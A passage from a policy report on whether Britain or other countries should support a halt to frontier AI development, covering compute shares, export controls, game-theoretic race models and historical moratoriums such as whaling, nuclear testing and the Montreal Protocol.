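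A halt could also raise k. American chip companies would lose some of their best customers and look for others. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Researchers who lost their work might also move abroad. If the American government halted frontier training while relaxing its export controls, the halt could cause very little delay.

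### Where the computing power and the developers are

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates data-centre capacity for the end of 2026. The figures cover all data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and office software, so they are only a rough guide to frontier AI.

| Region | Capacity, in gigawatts | Share of the total |
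|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 | 50% |
| China | 24 | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 15 | 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 14 | 13% |
| Latin America | 2 | 2% |

The American lead in AI chips is much larger than the lead in buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia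 produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei.

Despite the chip shortage, China may still be able to train a frontier model by itself. Under the assumptions used for the treaty's chip limit, the Horinger site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less compute than that. The shortage does more to limit experiments and customer service capacity, which also require chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, according to Epoch AI, so labs prefer Western ones but can train on domestic chips at extra cost.

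Britain's influence over a halt depends on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but is owned by the American company Alphabet. Epoch AI records its Gemini models as both American and British. Britain looks more important if one counts the company's researchers there than if one counts its ownership or Google's computing power, most of which is in the United States. A British ban on training runs at data centres in the country would barely affect Gemini. A ban that also stopped people in Britain from designing or directing such runs would affect it considerably, at least until the company reorganised.

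### When frontier work moves abroad

Suppose a share s of the world's frontier work takes place in the country that halts, and a fraction r of that work moves elsewhere. The reduction in frontier work worldwide is

**s × (1 − r)**

Nobody publishes reliable figures for either quantity, so the values below are illustrative.

| Halt | s | r | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, with controls on moving chips and model weights | 80% | 10% | 72% |
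| United States, while other countries welcome its labs | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| United Kingdom, data centres only | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| United Kingdom, including staff who direct runs abroad | 8% | 60% | 3.2% |

Even if progress slowed in proportion to the lost work, a British reduction of 3.2% would lengthen METR's doubling time by less than four days, from 3.6 months to about 3.7. The true effect would probably be smaller, because companies do not pool their efforts and the leading ones in California would lose nothing.

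The fraction of development that moves abroad depends on which resources have to move. A company can copy model weights across a border in hours and hire people abroad within months, but chips need buildings and power supplies that take years to build. Other countries have room to absorb a small country's share easily, but they couldn't absorb the American share quickly, because the rest of the world has only about as much data-centre capacity as the United States, and much of it is full or unsuitable.

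Developers can also move work abroad without moving their chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A halt that covered only domestic data centres would encourage developers to use foreign computing in the same way. A law could instead forbid the country's companies and residents to take part in frontier training anywhere, which would lower r but be harder to enforce.

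### Power over a developer: the June 2026 order

A government has the most power over companies within its jurisdiction. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

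In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the export controls unprecedented. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the controls ended on 30 June, after the Commerce Department had reviewed its national security concerns.

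The episode shows that a government can quickly take a frontier model off the world market without a new law. It is weaker evidence about a moratorium. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so such an order leaves American staff free to keep training the next model. It also doesn't restrict foreign models. Kimi K3 came out barely two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, and customers who had lost access without warning had a new reason to want an alternative. If Washington used such orders often, it would push foreign buyers towards models that it can't switch off.

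Britain's nearest equivalent would be an order to DeepMind's British operations, and Alphabet could respond by moving sensitive work to California.

### Power over chips

Two small economies, the Netherlands and Taiwan, have chipmaking companies that neither superpower can quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it needs a Dutch licence to export them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. South Korea matters almost as much because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors.

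The restrictions on China show that such controls can have a large effect. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Using the same power against the United States would be a very different step, and some of the ways round it are already familiar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) refers to "TSMC's Secret Pipeline to China", and smugglers and intermediaries would presumably serve American buyers as willingly as Chinese ones. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, and Intel already has lithography machines installed. Existing chips would keep working for years, and much recent progress has come from algorithms, so cutting off new chips would slow development only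 gradually. ASML could act faster by withholding spare parts and engineers, without which its machines eventually fail.

The likely punishment is the stronger deterrent. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so Washington could cut off a component that the Dutch cannot replace. Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against a possible Chinese attack, so its government would be reckless to cut off chips to American AI companies. China also retaliated when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, in September 2025. Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch suspended their order within two months.

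### Power over a market

A country without chip factories or frontier labs can still set conditions for selling AI to its people. This works as long as complying costs a company less than losing the market. A developer would probably accept two weeks of extra testing to keep its British customers, but it would not stop training its next model to keep them, because Britain accounts for only a small part of its sales. The European Union could ask for more, but even it would struggle to make developers halt training this way.

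In October 2026, the British government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would extend this kind of power to AI companies anywhere in the world. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad discretion to inspect companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that don't comply. The bill could cover a foreign developer because a British energy company or data centre uses its model. Smith is critical of the clause and complains that it arrived so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it.

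As Smith describes it, the clause concerns the security of British services and would not let ministers order a halt to training in another country. It fits poorly with Reynolds's later statement that he did not want independent testing before release to become a legal duty. Perhaps ministers want to be able to order tests in particular cases without requiring them of everyone.

A company with no British staff or assets could ignore a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London and would find it harder to do so, but they could keep their best models out of the country. If a British firm ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, the developer might not know, and sanctions on the developer would not remove the copy. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU,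 compared with the US. She blames regulatory friction. That is plausible for the EU, but Britain has no general AI law, so companies must also have had other reasons.

### When each side would rather continue

The effect on other countries is easiest to see with only two countries. Suppose A and B each choose whether to halt frontier development or continue. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

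| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B halts, A gets 5 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had halted.

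A conditional commitment doesn't help here. Suppose A promises to halt if B does. Once B has halted, A gets 3 by keeping its promise and 5 by breaking it. B can foresee this, so it won't rely on the promise. A unilateral halt is even worse, since it gives B its favourite outcome.

The countries could escape the prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs to make cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch a cheating country with probability d, and the penalty takes F points off its payoff, cheating yields 5 − dF on average. Once dF is greater than 2, a country does better to halt if the other halts, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 4 with a better-than-even chance of detection would be enough.

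### When each side would halt if the other did

Now suppose both governments come to believe that a lone developer would probably lose control of its own system. Winning the race is then worth less, so the payoff for continuing alone falls from 5 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. A prefers to halt if B halts, because 3 is better than 2, and to continue if B continues. It is stable for both countries to halt or for both to continue, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will halt with probability q, then halting is worth 3q to A and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Halting is better when q is more than one half.

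A conditional commitment can matter here because B has reason to believe it, since A gains nothing by breaking its promise after B has halted. The promise may therefore raise B's estimate of q from, say, 40% to 60%, which is enough to change B's decision. The condition also protects A if B continues. An unconditional halt would then leave A with 0, while a conditional one would leave it with 1, the same as it would have had anyway.

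A unilateral halt could also work in an assurance game, since B would rather join than continue alone. But A would have to be confident that B saw the danger in the same way. If B were still playing the prisoner's dilemma, it would continue alone and get the payoff of 5.

### What models of the race add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a race with more than two competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses its own safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, also ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much teams mind losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

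If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

**s = Δ / e**

up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

This formula lets us compare withdrawals. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, with full enmity between them. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the runner-up withdraws, the lead grows to 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. If the leader withdraws instead, the team with 0.9 leads by 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. If the weakest team withdraws, nothing changes. In this model, a halt by one of the top two can make the remaining race safer even if no other team follows, because the remaining leader is further ahead and can be more cautious. A country in Britain's position is closer to the third team than to the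 top two.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams, more enmity and more information about rivals' capabilities can each increase the danger. An inspector who reveals that two countries have similar capabilities might therefore make them less careful, unless the inspection is part of an agreement that restrains them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and an uncontrolled superintelligence is a loss of C. Losing without a catastrophe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the winner takes everything. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. The greater the uncertainty about the technology, σ, the less likely a head start or a sprint is to decide the race.

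For two equally capable states, their formulas give these ranges of C:

| Assumptions | Both race if C is | Each pauses if the other does | Both pause regardless if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

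The middle column is the assurance game, and it covers a wide range. If a government thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good, it should be willing to pause when its equal rival does, at least under the assumptions in the first row.

A mutual pause is harder to reach when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win four times in five if both made the same choice, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. At a cost of 2, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower prefers to race whatever the leader does, so both race. The follower would pause only if it put the cost above about 3.1. An American promise to pause might therefore fail to get China to pause, even if China believed it.

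The model makes a moratorium look better than it is in one respect. Its "pause" allows development to finish safely, so one of the two states still wins and collects the benefits, whereas in an actual halt nobody gets them until the halt ends. The 15% risk from racing is also a judgement based on expert surveys. If it were only 5%, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

Governments act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving towards restraint. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Co-author Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute and campaigns for a halt, so the paper's assumptions deserve close scrutiny, though his role is no reason to doubt its algebra. A president who calls extinction fears a "hoax" presumably puts C very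 low, and no conditional offer from another country will change his decision until he raises that estimate.

### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth or technology that are not superpowers. A coalition of them could try to move the leaders from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game. If trade penalties reduced the payoff for continuing alone by more than 2 points, each leader would do best to halt if the other halted.

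*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes a coalition whose members would restrict dangerous AI research at home and check on one another. They would also use trade and export controls to press other countries to join, and this pressure would grow as more countries joined. The plan is attractive because the coalition could begin without the United States or China.

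The idea of countries acting together looks strongest in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control much of what a frontier data centre needs, and Germany supplies the optics for ASML's chipmaking machines. If one of them imposed a ban, a superpower could single it out for punishment, as China did with the Netherlands over Nexperia. A superpower that punished all of them at once would do itself far more damage.

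But forming the coalition is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each member would like the others to bear the retaliation while it keeps selling, and a superpower could offer the most useful member a generous deal to leave. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for defence. Of the countries in the supply chain, only the Netherlands and Germany signed even the mild September call on frontier AI. A coalition strong enough to coerce both superpowers is therefore unlikely soon.

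Middle powers have more realistic ways to influence the leaders. They can help each superpower find out what the other would accept, which could raise q in the assurance game. Britain's G20 presidency gives it an opportunity to do this. Middle powers can also fund and publish safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that even unilateral research could make all countries' practices safer, and recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. These measures can raise the leaders' estimate of C or lower the risk, and nobody has a strong reason to retaliate against them.

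### Does a halt tie one hand behind a country's back?

Opponents of a halt often say that it would put a country at a competitive disadvantage. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

The objection is largely right about a long unilateral halt by the leader. If the follower is seven months behind and keeps up its old pace, the United States would lose its lead in seven months and then fall behind. The new leader would be a country that had not agreed to any limits. The objection is weaker against a short halt. A three-month halt would leave about four months of the lead, and safety researchers could use the time. For the same reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to pace themselves even without a deal with China, and to stop Chinese labs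 from distilling their models in the meantime.

Britain does not lead in frontier AI, but a unilateral halt would still cause it to lose DeepMind's research in London, the jobs and tax revenue that come with it, and some of its influence over how a leading company behaves. The halt would slow frontier development worldwide by days. These losses would outweigh the benefit unless Britain's example persuaded other countries to halt too, and nothing in the positions of the US or Chinese governments suggests that it would.

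The objection mostly fails against a conditional commitment, because the country can continue development until its rivals have stopped. A rival could still cheat after everyone has agreed, which is a reason to insist on inspection before halting. A promise that takes effect only when the others sign also doesn't require anyone to hold back during negotiations, which addresses a leading country's worry that talks would drag on while its companies held back in expectation of a deal.

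Britain would give up little by making a commitment of this kind, and other governments would know that. The United States and China would not halt in exchange for a halt at DeepMind's London office. To influence them, Britain would have to offer something else they value, such as inspectors both might accept or a share of the research that a halt is meant to allow time for.

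## Learning from moratoriums in other fields

Governments have supported halts to technologies they did not have before, sometimes in large numbers. The results vary so widely that both supporters and opponents of a halt to AI can easily find a precedent that suits their case. Peers cited several in the Lords debate of January 2026, not always accurately. It is fairer to ask of every precedent what the states that endorsed a halt achieved, and whether it mattered if they had the technology themselves.

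### Deep-sea mining: 46 supporters and no moratorium

The campaign against deep-sea mining is the closest parallel still in progress, because governments are trying to stop an industry before it starts. Parts of the ocean floor hold potato-sized lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Outside national waters, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes these the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, decides who may look for them. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, a July 2026 statement by the American campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, counts 31 exploration contracts, but nobody has yet mined commercially.

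Support for a halt to deep seabed mining has grown steadily. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations Discuss Deep Seabed Mining in International Waters Amid Growing Concerns* (2024) counted 32 supporting states in October 2024. There were 38 by July 2025, according to allAfrica's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action*, and 46 by July 2026, about a quarter of the International Seabed Authority's members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

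The 46 countries that support a halt to deep-sea mining disagree about what form it should take. Reitsma (2026) writes in *Movement towards a mining moratorium* that most favour a "precautionary pause" for research and rule-making, a smaller group wants a formal agreement, and only France wants a complete ban. France's position is unclear, though, because its ocean ambassador proposed a pause of 10 to 15 years at the International Seabed Authority in 2025.

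Some supporters of a pause on deep-sea mining have a stake in the industry. France and Germany both back a pause, and both won seats on the International Seabed Authority's 36-member Council that are reserved for the largest investors in seabed work.

The ISA has not adopted a moratorium, but it has not finished its mining rules either. The Council must adopt those rules by consensus, so a few determined members can delay them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many contractors are spending much less than they had planned and blame the missing rules. Supporters of a pause probably contributed to the delay, but members also disagree about royalties, environmental limits and compensation for countries that mine on land, which would have slowed the rules anyway.

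The same supporters would find it harder to stop a particular mine. If the ISA's technical commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's interest groups. Exploration also continues. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) criticizes the Council for extending a contract held by a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that is also seeking American permission to mine.

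### The American decision to go it alone

The United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company applied through its US subsidiary, and the responsible agency certified its exploration application. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December.

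The American government has decided to license mining unilaterally, but it had not yet issued a licence for the international seabed when the company made that forecast in November. Later that month, Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, but these are in US federal waters, where the ISA has no jurisdiction.

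Members of the International Seabed Authority defended the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in July 2026, and many condemned unilateral mining. But they could not agree to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for its opinion, although Russia and China supported the idea. Endorsing a moratorium on deep-sea mining had given 46 governments no power over a state outside the treaty that was able to mine.

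The supporters may have more power over the company's suppliers and customers. In *Combating unregulated mining*, Wang (2026) proposes copying the rules against illegal fishing, which let ports and markets turn away a catch even if the ship's home country never joined the fishing treaty. Greenpeace International argues that the Netherlands, Canada and the UK already have a legal duty to stop their companies from helping. The company might also have few customers, since 71 companies, including Apple, BMW and Volkswagen, have signed an appeal for a moratorium.

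Norway's halt on deep-sea mining is the firmest so far. JURIST's *UN commends Norway decision to halt issuance of deep-sea mining licences* reports that the government will issue no licences until at least the end of 2029 and will withhold public money. Norway could do this because the seabed is its own. The decision came out of a budget deal with small domestic parties, so foreign endorsements were at most a background influence.

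Unlike a moratorium on deep-sea mining, a moratorium on frontier AI development would interrupt a huge existing business. It would also be harder to enforce, because AI models can be copied and run elsewhere, while a mining ship has to stay at sea for months where satellites can see it.

### Whaling: how countries without whalers won a vote

Non-whaling states achieved much more, because a treaty gave them votes. Any country could join the International Whaling Commission, and a three-quarters majority could change the catch limits. Membership more than doubled in the decade before 1982 as non-whaling states joined, some encouraged by campaigners. In July 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season.

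Members of the International Whaling Commission that objected in time were exempt from its moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did so after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. The United States then gave those fishing rights to its own fleet anyway, so it could no longer use them as leverage.

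After the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect, Japan continued whaling under a clause that allows catches for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme in 2014, and in 2019 Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway has hunted whales commercially since 1993 under its original objection to the moratorium. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

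These approximate figures combine commercial and scientific catches and leave out subsistence hunting by Indigenous peoples.

| Period | Whales caught per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | More than 60,000 |
| Around the 1982 vote | 13,000 |
| Early 1990s | A few hundred |
| Mid-2000s | 1,900 |
| Early 2020s | 1,000 or fewer |

Most of the fall in catches came before the moratorium, because whalers had run out of large whales and the Commission had cut its quotas. Despite the objections and departures, catches have fallen by more than 90% since the vote, which is a considerable success for a rule that members could opt out of.

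AI has no equivalent of the Whaling Commission, and the United States and China would be unlikely to join a body in which other countries could outvote them on frontier development. Whaling was also a shrinking industry that no country needed for its defence.

### Nuclear testing: a halt among the states with the bomb

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the best example of rivals stopping together without a treaty. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests and just before the United States and Britain began theirs. It resumed testing in the autumn because the other two had not stopped. All three stopped in early November, as talks on a test ban opened in Geneva.

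The governments observing the nuclear testing moratorium were bound only by their own announcements. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare new tests, and on 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume. It tested two days later, and the United States followed within weeks.

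The halt to nuclear testing lasted almost three years, and then testing surged. The nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958 and 178 in 1962, the most in any year. The Soviet Union, which ended the halt, also had a head start because it could prepare in secret. Both are reasons to worry about how a halt to AI development would end, although the crisis over Berlin contributed to the 1961 surge.

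Even during the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos ran 35 very small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. The American government did not count them as tests. A halt to frontier training would presumably raise the same kind of dispute over whether small runs count.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear test ban treaty in August 1963, after years of deadlock over underground tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. So the three countries left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

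The United States and the Soviet Union never tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but about 70% of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests came after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. A moratorium that covered only large training runs could likewise push AI developers to shift their work to algorithms and post-training, where inspectors would see less.

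India, which had no nuclear weapons, called for a "standstill" on nuclear testing in 1954, after an American test contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This helped put a test ban on the UN's agenda, but the nuclear powers took another four years to stop testing, and they stopped when it suited their own interests.

Australia and New Zealand had more direct success. France had not signed the 1963 treaty and was still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific, so in 1973 the two countries took France to the International Court of Justice. The following year, French leaders said publicly that the atmospheric tests would end. The Court held that these statements bound France because France had intended to be bound, even though no other state had promised anything in return. France moved its tests underground. A government that announces a halt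 to AI development should therefore expect that a clear, unconditional statement may be legally binding.

The nuclear testing ban worked without inspectors because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. The main weakness of comparing it to an AI moratorium is that training runs don't produce fallout, so they are easier to hide.

### Biological weapons: a renunciation and a secret programme

In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attack. They also feared that poorer states could acquire such weapons cheaply, so the United States would gain if everyone gave them up.

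The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

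Nixon's decision helped produce a treaty that nearly every state has since joined, which shows that a unilateral halt can contribute to international agreement. But it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet program Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American work was continuing in secret. A country that halts frontier AI development alone would need to let its rivals see that it had stopped, or they might draw the same conclusion.

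The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for seventeen years without overturning the balance of power, because both sides had nuclear weapons. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a much shorter period of cheating on an AI moratorium could be disastrous. Nixon also gave up biological weapons that his advisers did not much want, while the American and Chinese governments badly want AI.

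### Ozone: did every country sign within two years?

Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was a precedent for rapid agreement. He said that "every country signed it within two years—during the Cold War", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

The treaty record differs. The table of dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* gives this sequence:

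- On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed.
- By 15 September 1988, the total had reached 45 states and the Community. Nobody signed after that, and later arrivals joined by accession instead.
- By the second anniversary, 45 states and the Community had ratified or acceded. The UN then had 159 members.
- China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.
- Timor-Leste joined on 16 September 2009, which made the treaty universal, as the United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions* confirms.

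Universal membership therefore took 22 years. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) also lists 46 signatures. The claim would be accurate if it said that 45 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed within a year. That is still impressive, and it is a better precedent for AI because it shows that the main producers can start without everyone else.

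The Montreal Protocol's drafters specified that it would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. This meant that no signatory would be bound while the biggest users stayed out, and that small countries could not delay the start.

An AI treaty could copy this rule using computing power as the measure, but a two-thirds threshold would be too low. On SemiAnalysis's estimates of data-centre capacity, the treaty would need the United States to take effect but not China, since all countries except China together have about 78%. To require both countries, the drafters would have to set the threshold at about 80% or name them in the treaty.

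Other countries joined the Montreal Protocol because of trade restrictions and financial aid. Parties agreed to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 the London Amendment created a fund to help developing countries switch to alternatives. According to UNEP, China and India each accepted the amendment on the day they joined the Protocol, which suggests that they had been waiting for the fund. World production of the controlled chemicals has since fallen by about 98%.

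Comparison with the Montreal Protocol makes an AI moratorium look more achievable than it is, for two reasons. Chemical companies could sell replacements for most uses of the banned chemicals, so they kept their customers. Scientists had also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and could measure it every year, whereas no instrument can measure how close developers are to losing control of AI.

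### Human embryos: a limit that cost nothing at first

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, with criminal penalties. At least a dozen countries later adopted the same limit in law or national guidelines, without a treaty.

Lord Hunt, repeating another peer's point, said that scientists could then keep embryos alive for only two days. That figure is too low, because the British team behind the first test-tube baby had reported in 1971 that it had grown embryos for at least five days. His argument still holds, because 14 days was well beyond what anyone could do.

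The limit spread partly because it allowed all the research that scientists could then carry out, and because an inspector could check it by counting days. Britain was also a leader in the field, so foreign regulators had a reason to look at its rules. Scientists did not come close to the limit until 2016, when two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. Pressure to relax it soon followed, and in 2024 the British fertility regulator proposed doubling it to 28 days.

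A moratorium on frontier AI would restrict developers immediately, so they would resist it from the start. The 14-day limit on embryo research that the Warnock report recommended in 1984 still means the same thing today, whereas a limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. At most, the Warnock precedent supports a ban on an AI capability that nobody has yet reached, agreed before any company depends on it.

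### Scoring frontier AI against the precedents

In the table, 2 means a feature made a halt easier, 1 means its effect was mixed, and 0 means it made a halt harder. The scores are judgements, and someone else could reasonably score several of the features a point higher or lower.

| Case | Visible activity | Few actors | Little value forgone | Good substitutes | Little military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
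| Deep-sea mining | 2: ships at sea | 2: 21 contractors | 2: no commercial mining yet | 2: mines on land | 1: metals for defence industries |
| Whaling | 1: visible ships, but false catch reports | 2: about ten countries | 2: shrinking industry | 2: other meat and oils | 2 |
| Nuclear tests above ground | 2: fallout | 2: three states, later five | 1: less freedom to test large weapons | 2: underground tests | 0 |
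| Biological weapons | 0: resembles vaccine work | 1: few programmes, many capable states | 2: unreliable weapons | 2: nuclear weapons | 0 |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | 2: measurable in the air | 1: few makers, many users | 1: large but replaceable market | 2: new chemicals | 2 |
| Embryos beyond 14 days | 0: inside laboratories | 1: many laboratories, few with the skill | 2: not yet possible | 1: animal and younger human embryos | 2 |
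| Frontier AI | 1: visible data centres, hidden computations | 2: a few companies, mostly in two countries | 0: very large expected gains | 1: existing models | 0 |

Frontier AI has the lowest total, 4 out of 10, and is the only case that scores zero for both value and military use. Biological weapons come next at 5. The states that gave up atmospheric tests could keep testing underground, and those that renounced biological weapons gave up little they valued. Under a moratorium, American and Chinese leaders would have to give up something they consider both lucrative and decisive in war, with only today's models as a substitute.

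States can still reach an agreement when the total is low, however, or fail to reach one when it is high. Deep-sea mining and whaling both score 9, but only whaling has a moratorium. This is partly because the Whaling Commission could decide by a three-quarters vote, while a single capable state outside the ISA can ignore it.

AI's two scores of zero could rise if American and Chinese leaders came to expect to lose control of their own AI systems, because they would then want those systems less. The score for the number of actors may fall, since cheaper training would let more developers reach the frontier.

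### What countries without the technology achieved

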